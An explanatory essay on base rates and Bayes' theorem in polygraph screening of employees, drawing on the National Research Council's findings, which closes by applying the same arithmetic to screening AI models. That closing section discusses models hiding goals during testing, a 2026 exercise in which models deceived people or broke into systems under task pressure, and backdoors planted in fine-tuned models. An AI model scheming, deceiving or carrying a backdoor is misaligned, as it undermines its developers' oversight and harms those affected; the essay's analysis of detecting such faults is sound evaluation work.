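Examiners also approach the two kinds of test with different expectations. In studies of specific incidents, often about half of the examinees are guilty, and the share is almost always above 20 percent. An examiner who screens mostly loyal employees expects to find nothing, which could change both the interview and the scoring. If so, the rarity of liars would make the test itself less accurate, in addition to raising the share of flagged people who are innocent. The evidence for this is thin. The National Research Council cites a 1994 study by Elaad, Ginton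 and Ben-Shakhar in which expectations affected how examiners scored charts that had earlier been inconclusive, but not how they scored clear ones. The same researchers later gave examiners an expectation before the test and found no effect, but that study covered only 28 examinations.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical tests do worse in general use than in their first trials partly because the people tested are different. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, in a paper that the National Research Council cites. Developers usually try a test first on people who are plainly ill and people who are plainly well. In ordinary practice, some ill people have early or mild disease, and those without the disease often have another condition. The resulting change in accuracy is called the spectrum effect.

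Suppose a laboratory tries a blood test for a cancer on 100 patients with advanced disease and 100 healthy volunteers. The test flags 95 of the patients and five of the volunteers. A clinic then uses it on 100 people who have the cancer and 100 who do not. Of those with cancer, 40 have advanced disease, and the test catches 38 of them. The other 60 have early disease, which releases less of the substance the test measures, and the test catches 30 of them. Of those without cancer, 60 are healthy, and three of them test positive. The other 40 have an inflammation that raises the level of the same substance, and 12 of them test positive.

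In the clinic, the test's sensitivity is 68 percent instead of 95 and its false positive rate is 15 percent instead of 5, so its balanced accuracy falls from 95 percent to 76.5 percent. The chemistry and the base rate are the same, with half of the people having cancer both times, so the drop comes entirely from the kinds of people in each group.

A mock-crime study resembles the laboratory trial because it compares people who have just committed a theft with people who have done nothing. Real screening also includes employees with half-remembered lapses or foreign friends, who may react like the patients with inflammation, and liars who have hidden something for years and no longer think about it much. The military researchers excluded the student with the Romanian roommate from their results, but innocent people like this student make a test less accurate in ordinary use.

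### Focused screening

Examiners can sometimes ask specific questions even when testing a whole group. The National Research Council describes a middle case, focused screening, in which investigators have no particular act in mind but know what the people they are looking for would know. One of its examples is the hundreds of detainees US forces held after the fighting in Afghanistan in late 2001, whom interrogators could ask about the locations and layout of Al Qaeda training camps. Another is the search for whoever made the anthrax that killed several Americans in autumn 2001. Investigators could test people with access to anthrax in US biological weapons facilities for signs that they were hiding knowledge of how to make anthrax of that grade.

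Questions like these avoid much of the vagueness of security screening, and they suit the concealed information test. The committee thought that polygraph tests could be more accurate in such cases, but it based this view on theory and limited evidence and gave no figures. The concealed information test can also show only what a person knows, not what they did with that knowledge. A detainee may have heard about a camp from someone else, and a scientist may know how to prepare anthrax without having mailed any.

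The proportion of guilty people in focused screening is also likely to fall between those in the other two uses. The committee put the base rate in criminal investigations at 10 percent or more, and the rate of serious offenders among national security employees at a small fraction of 1 percent. Members of Al Qaeda might have made up a sizeable share of the detainees, so a positive result for a detainee would have been far more likely to be correct than one for an employee at a weapons laboratory.

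## How a low base rate turns most positives into false alarms

Even if the polygraph were as accurate with general questions as with specific ones, the rarity of spies would still be a problem. The National Research Council isolates this problem with a hypothetical test that has an accuracy index of 0.90. It changes the population from the earlier example of 100 suspects but keeps the same threshold, so the test still flags 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of truthful people.

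Suppose an agency gives this test to 10,000 employees of a national laboratory, 10 of whom are spies. The test flags eight of the spies. It also flags 16 percent of the other 9,990 employees, or 1,598 people. In all, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. If police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so five out of six people who failed would be guilty. The test flags innocent people at the same rate in both groups, but the laboratory group has almost twice as many innocent people and only 10 guilty ones.

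### Bayes' theorem in counts and odds

This calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Written with rates instead of counts, it is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which here means the number of true cases compared with the number of innocent ones. Before the test, the odds that a laboratory employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The test keeps 80 percent of the first number and 16 percent of the second, so among the people flagged, the odds are five times as high. In general:

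odds after a positive = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

A failed test is equally strong evidence against a suspect and an employee because it multiplies the odds of guilt by five in both cases. A suspect's odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 5 to 1, while an employee's start at 1 to 999 and rise to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. The suspect's odds were already high before the test because the police had other reasons for suspicion.

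The false positive index is these odds turned upside down:

false positive index = (false positive rate ÷ sensitivity) × ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate)

The false positive index is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2, for the suspects and 0.2 × 999, or about 200, for the employees. The positive predictive value is 1 ÷ (1 + false positive index).

The first part of the formula depends on the test and its threshold, and the second only on who takes the test. The first part rises if vague questions make the test less accurate, and the second rises if spies are rare. The two effects multiply, but either can occur without the other. Suppose police investigating a burglary test all 1,000 residents of a village, one of whom is the burglar. The question is specific, but the test will still flag about 160 innocent residents. By contrast, most of the applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport had lied about something.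 In a group where three-quarters are lying, even if a test has an index of only 0.80 and is set to catch 80 percent of liars, 87 percent of the people it flags would be liars.

### The same test at three thresholds

The committee calculated results for both populations at three thresholds.

| Liars caught | Guilty suspects flagged | Innocent suspects flagged | Flagged suspects who are guilty | Spies flagged | Other employees flagged | Flagged employees who are spies |
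|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 83% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 94% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 98% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

Between 2 and 17 percent of positives are wrong among the suspects, compared with between 95 and 99.5 percent among the employees. A higher threshold makes a positive result stronger evidence, and at the highest threshold, failing the test multiplies the odds of guilt by about 51 instead of five. But even then, the test flags almost 20 loyal employees for each spy it catches, and it misses eight of the 10 spies.

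The National Research Council considers these figures optimistic because it doubts that polygraph screening reaches an index of 0.90 in practice. It also notes that the test result doesn't distinguish the spy from the loyal employees who failed, so the agency must investigate them all or leave them under suspicion. In 2002 a commission on FBI security, led by former FBI director William Webster, reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and that the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some of them for years.

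### The model behind the figures

Two tests with the same accuracy index can flag different numbers of innocent people, because curves of different shapes can have the same area under them. To estimate that number from the index, the committee used the equal-variance binormal model, which assumes that truthful people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that liars' scores follow another with the same spread but a higher centre. If the spreads are equal, a single pair of rates is enough to draw the whole accuracy curve, as the National Research Council explains in an appendix.

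Let d be the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. If someone picks a liar and a truthful person at random, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with its centre at d and a standard deviation of √2. The accuracy index is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

A = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

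For an accuracy index of 0.80, d ÷ √2 must be 0.84, which makes d 1.19. To catch half of the liars, the examiner sets the threshold at the centre of the liars' curve, 1.19 standard deviations above the centre for truthful people. About 11.7 percent of truthful people score above that threshold. At a base rate of one half, dividing 11.7 by 50 gives a false positive index of 0.23, so 81 percent of positives are right. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive index is 999 times as large, or about 234 (the committee prints 232), so only 0.4 percent of positives are right.

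For an index of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the same steps give a false positive rate of 16.6 percent, or about 1,660 false alarms among the 9,990 loyal employees. The committee's table lists 1,598 because it uses a rate of 16 percent, while a note elsewhere in the volume gives 1,664. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

The committee chose this model for its simplicity and warned readers not to take the results literally, although it expected any realistic curve to give numbers of the same order of magnitude. The figures for the highest threshold need the most caution. The model puts only about 0.4 percent of innocent people above that threshold, and half of the laboratory datasets in the review contain 48 people or fewer, including the guilty. If a test wrongly flagged 10 percent of innocent people, a study with 24 innocent participants would still produce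 no false positives about 8 percent of the time. Studies this small cannot measure a rate of 0.4 percent, so the figure of 39 false alarms comes mainly from the assumed shape of the bell curve, though the factor of 999 does not depend on the model.

### Why the base rate outweighs accuracy

*False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the committee's National Academies Press volume, gives the index for a range of base rates and accuracies. These are the figures for a test that catches 80 percent of liars.

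| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |

Suppose an agency starts with a test that has an accuracy index of 0.90 and uses it on suspects, half of whom are guilty. It wrongly flags 0.21 innocent people for each guilty one. If accuracy falls to 0.80 and the population stays the same, the figure rises to 0.45, and about 69 percent of positives are still right. If accuracy stays at 0.90 but the agency tests employees, only one in 1,000 of whom is a spy, the figure rises to 208. If both things happen, it is 452. The loss of accuracy roughly doubles the number of innocent people flagged for each true case, and the change of population multiplies it by about 1,000. (The fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is only an illustration.)

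The threshold also matters less than the base rate. With an accuracy index of 0.90 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an agency that sets the threshold to catch 20 percent of spies instead of 80 percent cuts the number of false positives per spy caught from 208 to 20. Even then, the great majority of positives are false.

The base rate dominates here because all of these tests are only moderately accurate. Across the committee's tables, the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity ranges from about 0.02 to 0.74, a factor of 37. A sufficiently accurate test could overcome a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For half of its positives to be right, the false positive index must be 1, so the sensitivity must be 999 times the false positive rate. A test that catches 80 percent of spies could therefore flag no more than 0.08 percent of innocent people, or eight of the 9,990 loyal employees, whereas the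 committee's hypothetical test flags 1,598.

Under the binormal model, a test this good would need an accuracy index of about 0.998. Even a test that caught only two of the 10 spies would need an index of about 0.97 for half of its positives to be right. The median index in laboratory polygraph studies of specific incidents was 0.86. The National Research Council therefore concludes that screening for something rarer than 1 in 1,000 requires far more accuracy than anyone can expect from the polygraph. Doctors occasionally screen for conditions that rare, but they use a much more accurate test or have a better test to give patients who test positive.

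### The history of the argument

Long before the committee's report, Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this argument to the tests that clinical psychologists used to diagnose patients and predict how they would fare. A psychologist who knows that a condition is rare can be right about nearly everyone by always predicting that the patient doesn't have it. Meehl and Rosen therefore held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Nobody could tell whether most tests met this standard, because researchers almost never reported base rates.

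The committee's hypothetical test fails this standard at all three thresholds when the agency uses it on employees. It classifies 84, 97 and 99.5 percent of them correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 99.9 percent. At the highest threshold, the test makes 47 mistakes (39 false alarms and eight missed spies), while passing everyone makes 10. Compared with passing everyone, each true positive removes one mistake and each false positive adds one, so a test makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of its positives are correct.

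This way of counting treats all mistakes as equally serious. An agency might reasonably accept 39 needless investigations to catch two spies, so the count does not determine whether screening is worthwhile. It does show that a high percentage correct is no evidence that a screening test works.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake the share of patients with a condition who show a sign for the share of people showing the sign who have the condition. With the polygraph, this would mean hearing that 80 percent of spies fail the test and concluding that 80 percent of those who fail are spies. In the laboratory example, the correct figure is 0.5 percent. Among the suspects it is 83 percent, close enough to 80 percent that an examiner who made this mistake in criminal work would hardly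 ever notice it.

Murphy (1987), in *Detecting Infrequent Deception*, examined this problem for lie detectors when routine polygraph screening was being proposed. Murphy's equations showed that a test would need far more accuracy to detect rare lies than even the polygraph's most enthusiastic supporters claimed. On this view, the long dispute over the polygraph's accuracy did not affect the case for screening.

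Even a test that catches every liar can be mostly wrong about the people it flags. The share of its positives that are right depends only on the base rate and the share of truthful people who fail. Suppose one person in 10 is lying and the test misses none. For half of its positives to be right, it can flag at most 11 percent of truthful people, and for 90 percent to be right, at most 1.2 percent. If one person in 1,000 is lying, these limits fall to 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. Murphy describes these limits as extremely restrictive once the base rate is below 10 percent.

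The dispute over accuracy still matters, however. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 would lead to fewer than half as many needless investigations per spy caught as a test with an index of 0.80. But with either test, a positive result would probably be wrong.

The National Research Council committee, citing Murphy, argues that if a polygraph programme flags 100 people and only one of them is lying, an official would need strong evidence from elsewhere before deciding that a particular person is the liar. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for border checks, repeats the committee's argument about low base rates.

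### When nobody knows the base rate

The base rate in screening is never known, because successful spies go undetected. The committee accepts this but argues that rough limits can be set. It counts one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. It considers the base rate almost certainly far below 1 percent, even if the true number of serious threats in the security agencies were 10 times the number reported in the press.

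The National Academies Press' *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening*, another appendix to the volume, describes how an analyst might estimate the base rate of spies. The analyst would start with the 139 Americans known to have been officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, add estimates of the spies whom the authorities caught but did not report and of those they never caught, and then divide the total by the number of people with access to important secrets. The two added numbers are largely guesses, so the appendix recommends trying a range of assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

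The conclusion about the share of positives that are right changes very little. The hypothetical test with an index of 0.90, set to catch 80 percent of spies, is right about half of the people it flags only if one employee in six is a spy. With an index of 0.80, almost one in three would have to be a spy. Even if the 0.90 test were set to catch only 20 percent of spies, about one employee in 50 would have to be a spy. An agency can tell that its base rate is below these levels without knowing the exact rate. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the 0.90 test set to catch 80 percent of spies wrongly flags about 2,000 people for each spy it catches, instead of 200. At 1 in 100,000, it wrongly flags about 20,000.

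An agency can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing whom to test. The Webster commission recommended testing only the FBI staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council committee replied that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives but not the chance that a loyal employee will fail or that a given positive will be wrong. A given positive is less likely to be wrong, however, if spies are more common in the smaller group than among the whole staff. If 1 in 100 people in that group were spies instead of 1 in 1,000, the false positive index, which is the number of false positives per true positive, would fall from 208 to 21. Choosing the group well would help as much as a large improvement in the test, although about 95 percent of the positives would still be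 wrong.

The base rate also depends on what the agency is looking for. Passing classified information to someone without clearance, including what examiners call "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's screening programme, 85 showed a significant response, and the department cleared them all after they admitted to minor infractions. If the aim was to find spies, all 85 were false positives, unless some of them were hiding something worse. Some officials nevertheless took the results as proof of high accuracy, because everyone flagged had something to admit.

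If the aim was to find any infraction, the 85 admissions are still poor evidence that the test works. Many people told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. With a base rate that high, nearly every positive would be correct even if the test were useless. The committee suggested a comparison in which examiners would also question employees who had passed, treating them as if they had failed. If most of these employees also admitted to something, the department's 85 successes would show only that minor infractions are common.

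## What a pass is worth and how agencies set the threshold

An agency can choose the threshold, though it can do little about the rarity of spies or the accuracy of the polygraph. The National Research Council calls a threshold "suspicious" if it flags many people and "friendly" if it flags few. In the Council's examples for a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, the suspicious threshold catches 88 percent of liars but also flags half of the truthful people. The friendly threshold flags 12 percent of truthful people but catches only half of the liars.

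The committee stresses that setting the score at which an examiner reports deception is a policy choice rather than a technical one. The agencies it met showed little awareness of this, and perhaps some resistance to the idea, because an adjustable threshold makes the polygraph sound less objective. An examiner can also effectively shift the threshold without changing the scoring rule, by running the test in a way that makes people react more or less strongly.

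### Choosing a threshold for a rare offence

When spies are rare, nearly all of a test's mistakes are false positives, so a lenient threshold produces fewer mistakes in total. But a missed spy may do far more harm than a needless investigation. In the committee's hypothetical laboratory, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, moving the threshold to catch 80 percent of spies instead of 20 percent finds six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees. The stricter threshold therefore makes sense only if missing one spy is worse than wrongly flagging about 260 loyal people. In a group of suspects, half of whom are guilty, the same change wrongly flags about one more innocent person for every four extra guilty people it catches.

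The committee declined to assign values to these mistakes because it saw no scientific way to compare, for example, morale at the national laboratories with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It did explain how the harm varies by job. Wrongly rejecting an applicant usually harms an agency less than losing a trained employee, and a nuclear physicist is harder to replace than a baggage screener. A threshold that flags more people therefore makes more sense for applicants for baggage-screening jobs than for physicists already at work. It also makes more sense when the job gives access to secrets that could do great damage if revealed.

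### How much a pass lowers the odds

A pass lowers the odds that someone is a spy, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much:

odds after a pass = odds before × ((1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false positive rate))

If the test catches 80 percent of spies and flags 16 percent of loyal employees, it passes 20 percent of spies and 84 percent of loyal employees. A pass multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by 0.20 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.24. If the test catches only 20 percent of spies and flags 0.4 percent of loyal employees, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.996, or about 0.80. These results are for the laboratory, where one employee in 1,000 is a spy.

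| Spies caught | Spies who pass | Other employees who pass | Spies per 1,000 people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8,392 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 5 | 9,650 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 8 | 9,951 | 0.80 |

At the friendliest threshold, an employee who passes is still about four-fifths as likely to be a spy as one who never took the test. An official could truthfully report that 99.92 percent of those who passed were loyal, but that is barely above the 99.9 percent for the whole staff. Passing at a friendly threshold is also weak evidence that a suspect is innocent. A suspect with an even chance of being guilty before the test still has a 45 percent chance after passing at the friendliest threshold, compared with 19 percent at the strictest.

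The friendliest threshold also gives the highest percentage of correct results, 99.5 percent. Almost all of these are passes for loyal employees, and missing eight of the 10 spies lowers the percentage by 0.08 points. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, is only about 60 percent.

### The thresholds agencies used

Judging by how few people failed, several US agencies used friendly thresholds. The Defense Department reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, 290 people, or 3 percent, "gave significant responses and/or provided substantive information". The FBI tested 700 staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow for years. Its director said in April 2002 that fewer than 1 percent of them still had unresolved results.

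The National Research Council used figures like these to estimate how many spies such programmes would catch. If nearly all the positives are false, the share of people flagged is close to the false positive rate. The bell-curve model then gives the sensitivity, the share of spies flagged, from that rate.

| Accuracy index | Spies caught if 3% of people test positive | Spies caught if 1% test positive |
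|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

The two agencies' figures measure slightly different things. The Defense Department's 290 people include some who may have volunteered information without reacting strongly on the chart. The FBI's figure leaves out anyone who reacted at first and then satisfied the examiners. But a spy who explains away a suspicious chart has still passed, so the final verdicts are the right basis for judging what a pass is worth. At an index of 0.80, a Defense Department pass would lower a risk of 1 in 1,000 only to about 0.78 in 1,000.

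The Central Intelligence Agency had the opposite problem, with several hundred unresolved cases. The Webster commission described "a devastating effect on morale" there and wanted the FBI to avoid repeating it. Agencies can prevent such a backlog by flagging fewer people, but then they miss more spies.

### Why Hanssen would probably have passed

The committee considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken tests like the FBI's three times in 15 years of spying. It concluded that he would probably have done considerable damage before being detected. It also concluded that he most likely would never have been detected unless the test had an accuracy index of about 0.90, which it considered too optimistic.

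Based on the sensitivities in the table, a spy has an 87 percent chance of passing each test when the index is 0.80 and 1 percent of people test positive. If the results of three tests are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 66 percent. The chance of passing all three is 80 percent with an index of 0.70 and 34 percent with an index of 0.90. But someone who reacts weakly once may well do so again, which would make three passes more likely than these figures suggest. People who try to evade detection may lower the test's sensitivity further.

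Failing a polygraph test would not have identified Hanssen as a spy, because many loyal colleagues would have failed too. Examiners might also have attributed his result to a minor infraction, as the Department of Energy did for all 85 of its early positive results.

### Deterrence and admissions

The case for screening rests on deterrence and confessions as well as on the charts. A person who expects a lie-detector test may decide not to spy, or not to apply for the job, and an examinee who believes the machine has caught a lie may confess. The committee thought screening was probably useful in these ways. Security officials at several agencies told the committee that the polygraph uncovered far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did.

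The Defense Department gave 43,434 polygraph examinations in 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that published figures from an internal department study. The study counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct for 2010–11, or about one for every 11 examinations, and found that in most cases the information would not have come to light without the polygraph. The admissions ranged from minor security infractions to serious felonies, so the total does not show how many dangerous people the programme found.

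An agency could get many of these admissions with an inaccurate machine, as the experiment with the fake lie detector showed. The committee found no study that compared the accuracy of security decisions made with and without the polygraph. It could not tell whether the officials' successes came from the charts or from what it called the polygraph's mystique. Relying on admissions also does little to expose a trained spy who has decided not to confess.

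The evidence on deterrence is even thinner. The committee wrote that it was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" about what strengthens or weakens deterrence. The people a programme deters are hard to count because they do nothing an investigator could later discover. A 2006 report on workshops organised by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office concluded that the polygraph has value as a deterrent. But the report also called for more data on actual security breaches to help design and test new methods, according to the Congressional Research Service.

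Screening may still deter people when the threshold is friendly. An agency can question many people further while judging very few of them deceptive, and employees who do not know where the threshold lies may fear the test. The effect would be much weaker if everyone knew that nobody failed. The committee also expected random tests to deter people better than tests at fixed intervals. Screening can put off honest people too, including scientists who fear that a false positive will end their careers.

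### The danger of false reassurance

The test can deter employees or draw out admissions only if they believe in it, but the officials who read the results need to know its limits. The committee found that officials in several agencies, including the FBI, widely believed that a pass "cleared" a person of suspicion. Agencies did not normally investigate further when someone passed. The committee warned them not to relax other precautions just because an employee, or even a whole workforce, had passed.

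Suppose an agency has 10 spies and its other checks, such as monitoring and reviews of financial records, catch half of them. It adds a polygraph test with a friendly threshold that catches two. If staff stay as watchful as before, the other checks catch four of the remaining eight, and the total rises from five to six. But if staff relax because nearly everyone has passed, and the other checks catch only 30 percent of the remaining spies, the total falls to 4.4 on average. In this example, adding the polygraph reduces the number of spies caught if the other checks catch fewer than 37.5 percent of the spies who pass.

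Nobody has measured how much agencies relax after a pass, so these figures illustrate the danger but don't show how large it is. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' news release on its committee's findings, quoted the committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg, as saying, "National security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument." The release also warned of a false sense of security among lawmakers, employees in sensitive jobs, and the public.

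The Webster commission did not discuss what officials should conclude from a pass. A commission on security at the Department of Energy laboratories, led by John Hamre, recommended using the polygraph sparingly for screening and taking other measures to make espionage harder to commit and easier to detect. The committee welcomed this approach because those measures limit the damage done by spies who pass.

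Experts disagreed about whether screening did more good than harm. In 1999, senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted that polygraph testing by the Department of Energy would probably make the country less secure. But the researcher Vance MacLaren wrote in the journal *Polygraph* that existing screening procedures made "a valuable contribution" to national security. The Federation of American Scientists quotes both views in a list of writings on the polygraph.

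### The Department of Energy changes its rules

The National Research Council committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The Department of Energy at first proposed to keep using it for screening. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that the department's programme was compatible with the findings because it used a positive result only to start a detailed investigation. This partly addressed the concern about false positives but not the risk of missing spies, because a pass did not lead to an investigation.

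Senators of both parties criticized the proposal. Jeff Bingaman warned that false confidence in the test "can be the real danger to national security". In September 2003 Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told Congress that the department should reduce the number of people facing mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. He also wanted some random testing, citing the committee's view that random testing deters people better than predictable testing.

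The department's final rule, issued in 2006, allowed tests only for a "specific cause". The Congressional Research Service lists five:

- A counterintelligence review suggests that an employee or applicant may have certain undisclosed foreign ties.
- An employee will do work involving another agency that requires a polygraph test.
- An agency to which an employee is moving asks for a test.
- The department selects an employee for a random counterintelligence evaluation.
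- Investigators are looking into a specific incident.

Only the first and last causes arise from possible wrongdoing. The other three still allow screening of people nobody suspects, so the rule reduced screening without ending it. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–07. The rule also barred the department from denying someone access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result. The rule was still in force in February 2009.

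The Defense Department instead increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008 and began using outside contractors to give the tests. It had reported 11,566 examinations a year around 2002, and the total had more than doubled to 24,206 by 2011. Neither figure includes examinations at the National Security Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office. Most of the 2011 examinations were for screening. No official count since then appears to be public.

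### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

By spring 2025 the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department were using polygraphs to look for leakers, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). Examiners at the Pentagon tested senior officers, including Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Salon (2025) reported that the administration dropped the Pentagon programme within weeks. The White House had stepped in after Patrick Weaver, a political appointee, complained that Weaver's team might have to take the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

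That October, news emerged of a Pentagon plan to require random polygraph tests and nondisclosure agreements in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon to require nondisclosure agreements, random polygraph testing* (2025) put the number of people affected at about 5,000. The trade publication ClearanceJobs (2025) noted that many posts in these offices already required a screening polygraph, though contractors were more likely to face one than serving officers. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the plan seemed intended more "to intimidate the workforce and ensure tighter control" than to catch foreign spies.

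Random testing of this kind is screening. The base rate may be much higher than for espionage, because leaking unclassified information to a journalist is probably more common than spying. Even so, if the Pentagon tested all 5,000 people, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that flagged 3 percent of innocent people, about three-quarters of the leakers would pass. If leakers were few, about 150 innocent people would fail.

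In summer 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to several dozen people after the news media reported classified details of US weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that some of the country's highest-ranking military officials were among them. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) described tests of about 50 members of the Joint Staff. The tests were partly targeted, because investigators knew what had leaked and that very few people had access to it, and partly screening, because the questions also covered a range of other national security matters.

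Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. If a test flagged 16 percent of innocent people, as in the committee's laboratory example, about eight out of 50 innocent officials would fail, and the chance that all 50 would pass would be about 1 in 6,000. A result with no failures therefore suggests that the threshold was set to flag far fewer innocent people, or that examiners accepted people's explanations for their reactions. If the test flagged only 1 percent of innocent people, then even with an accuracy index of 0.90, a leaker in the group would have had about a 70 percent chance of passing.

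## Which population is tested when AI systems are screened

An agency that screens its staff tests one employee at a time, but people who screen AI systems first have to decide what counts as one case. A developer can test each of its leading models before release. A company that hosts other people's models can scan thousands of them, and an operator can check millions of conversations or tasks that one model has handled. Bayes' theorem applies to all three, but the base rates are very different, and so is what a tester learns from a correct positive.

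### A few leading models

Suppose one of the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of the day, wants to know whether a new model is hiding a goal during testing. The tester has no collection of confirmed cases to count, so they have to start from a prior, a judgement of how likely such a goal is before they see the test result.

The prior probability need not be small. Suppose it is 10 percent and the test performs like the hypothetical polygraph in the laboratory example, with 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false positive rate. Out of 100 models in this position, 10 would have a hidden goal. The test would flag eight of those and about 14 of the other 90, so a flagged model would have a 36 percent chance of having a hidden goal. A model that passed would have a 2.6 percent chance. The table gives the results for other priors.

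| Chance before the test | Chance after a positive | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 36% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 63% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 83% | 19% |

A prior of 10 percent is much closer to the base rate in criminal investigations than in employee screening. False alarms are also easier to handle when there are few models. A developer with ten models could expect one or two false alarms and could investigate each for weeks, while the laboratory in the earlier example had to clear 1,598 loyal employees.

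### How likely a hidden goal is

Published views on the prior differ widely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 percent that an AI trained by ordinary methods would behave well in training in order to gain power later, if it pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the Claude models it covers. Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. "Pervasive" excludes faults that appear only in certain contexts, which the company assesses separately.

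Mowshowitz (2026), an outside commentator, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's November 2026 model was still low. But a risk rating also depends on how much harm a fault could do and whether anyone would stop it, so it is not an estimate of the prior probability of a fault.

Carlsmith was estimating what training might produce in general, while Anthropic was judging particular models it had already examined, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other. They would still lead people to interpret the same test result very differently. A positive on the hypothetical test is probably a false alarm if "very unlikely" means 1 percent, but probably correct if the prior estimate is 25 percent.

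Taking a prior from a developer's overall judgement also risks counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic's argument rests partly on its own alignment assessment, the tests it ran on the models. If the new test was part of that assessment, its result has already affected the judgement. When Anthropic considers only how it trained these models, it reaches the weaker conclusion that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

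A small group of models may also share a fault. A developer's ten models share much of their training, so a prior of 10 percent could mean a 10 percent chance that all ten have a hidden goal, rather than one model in ten having one. There would then be a 90 percent chance that every positive was false.

As with employees, the base rate depends on what the tester is looking for. In 2026 Anthropic put eight of its models through a simulated hacking exercise that they could complete only by going outside the permitted targets. Each model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, in at least 12 percent of its runs. If the tester wants to know whether a model will ever do this under pressure to finish a task, the base rate in this group was 100 percent, and even a useless test would be right about every model it flagged. But Anthropic had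 built the exercise after real incidents, in which it found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task.

### Thousands of derived models

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Many people have done so, producing large collections of derived models. Screening such a collection is the closest match to screening employees.

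Suppose a company hosts 10,000 derived models and someone has planted a backdoor in 10 of them. The hypothetical test flags eight of the 10 and 1,598 clean models, the same numbers as in the example of the spies and loyal employees. If the false positive rate were only 1 percent, the test would flag about 100 clean models, and about 7 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

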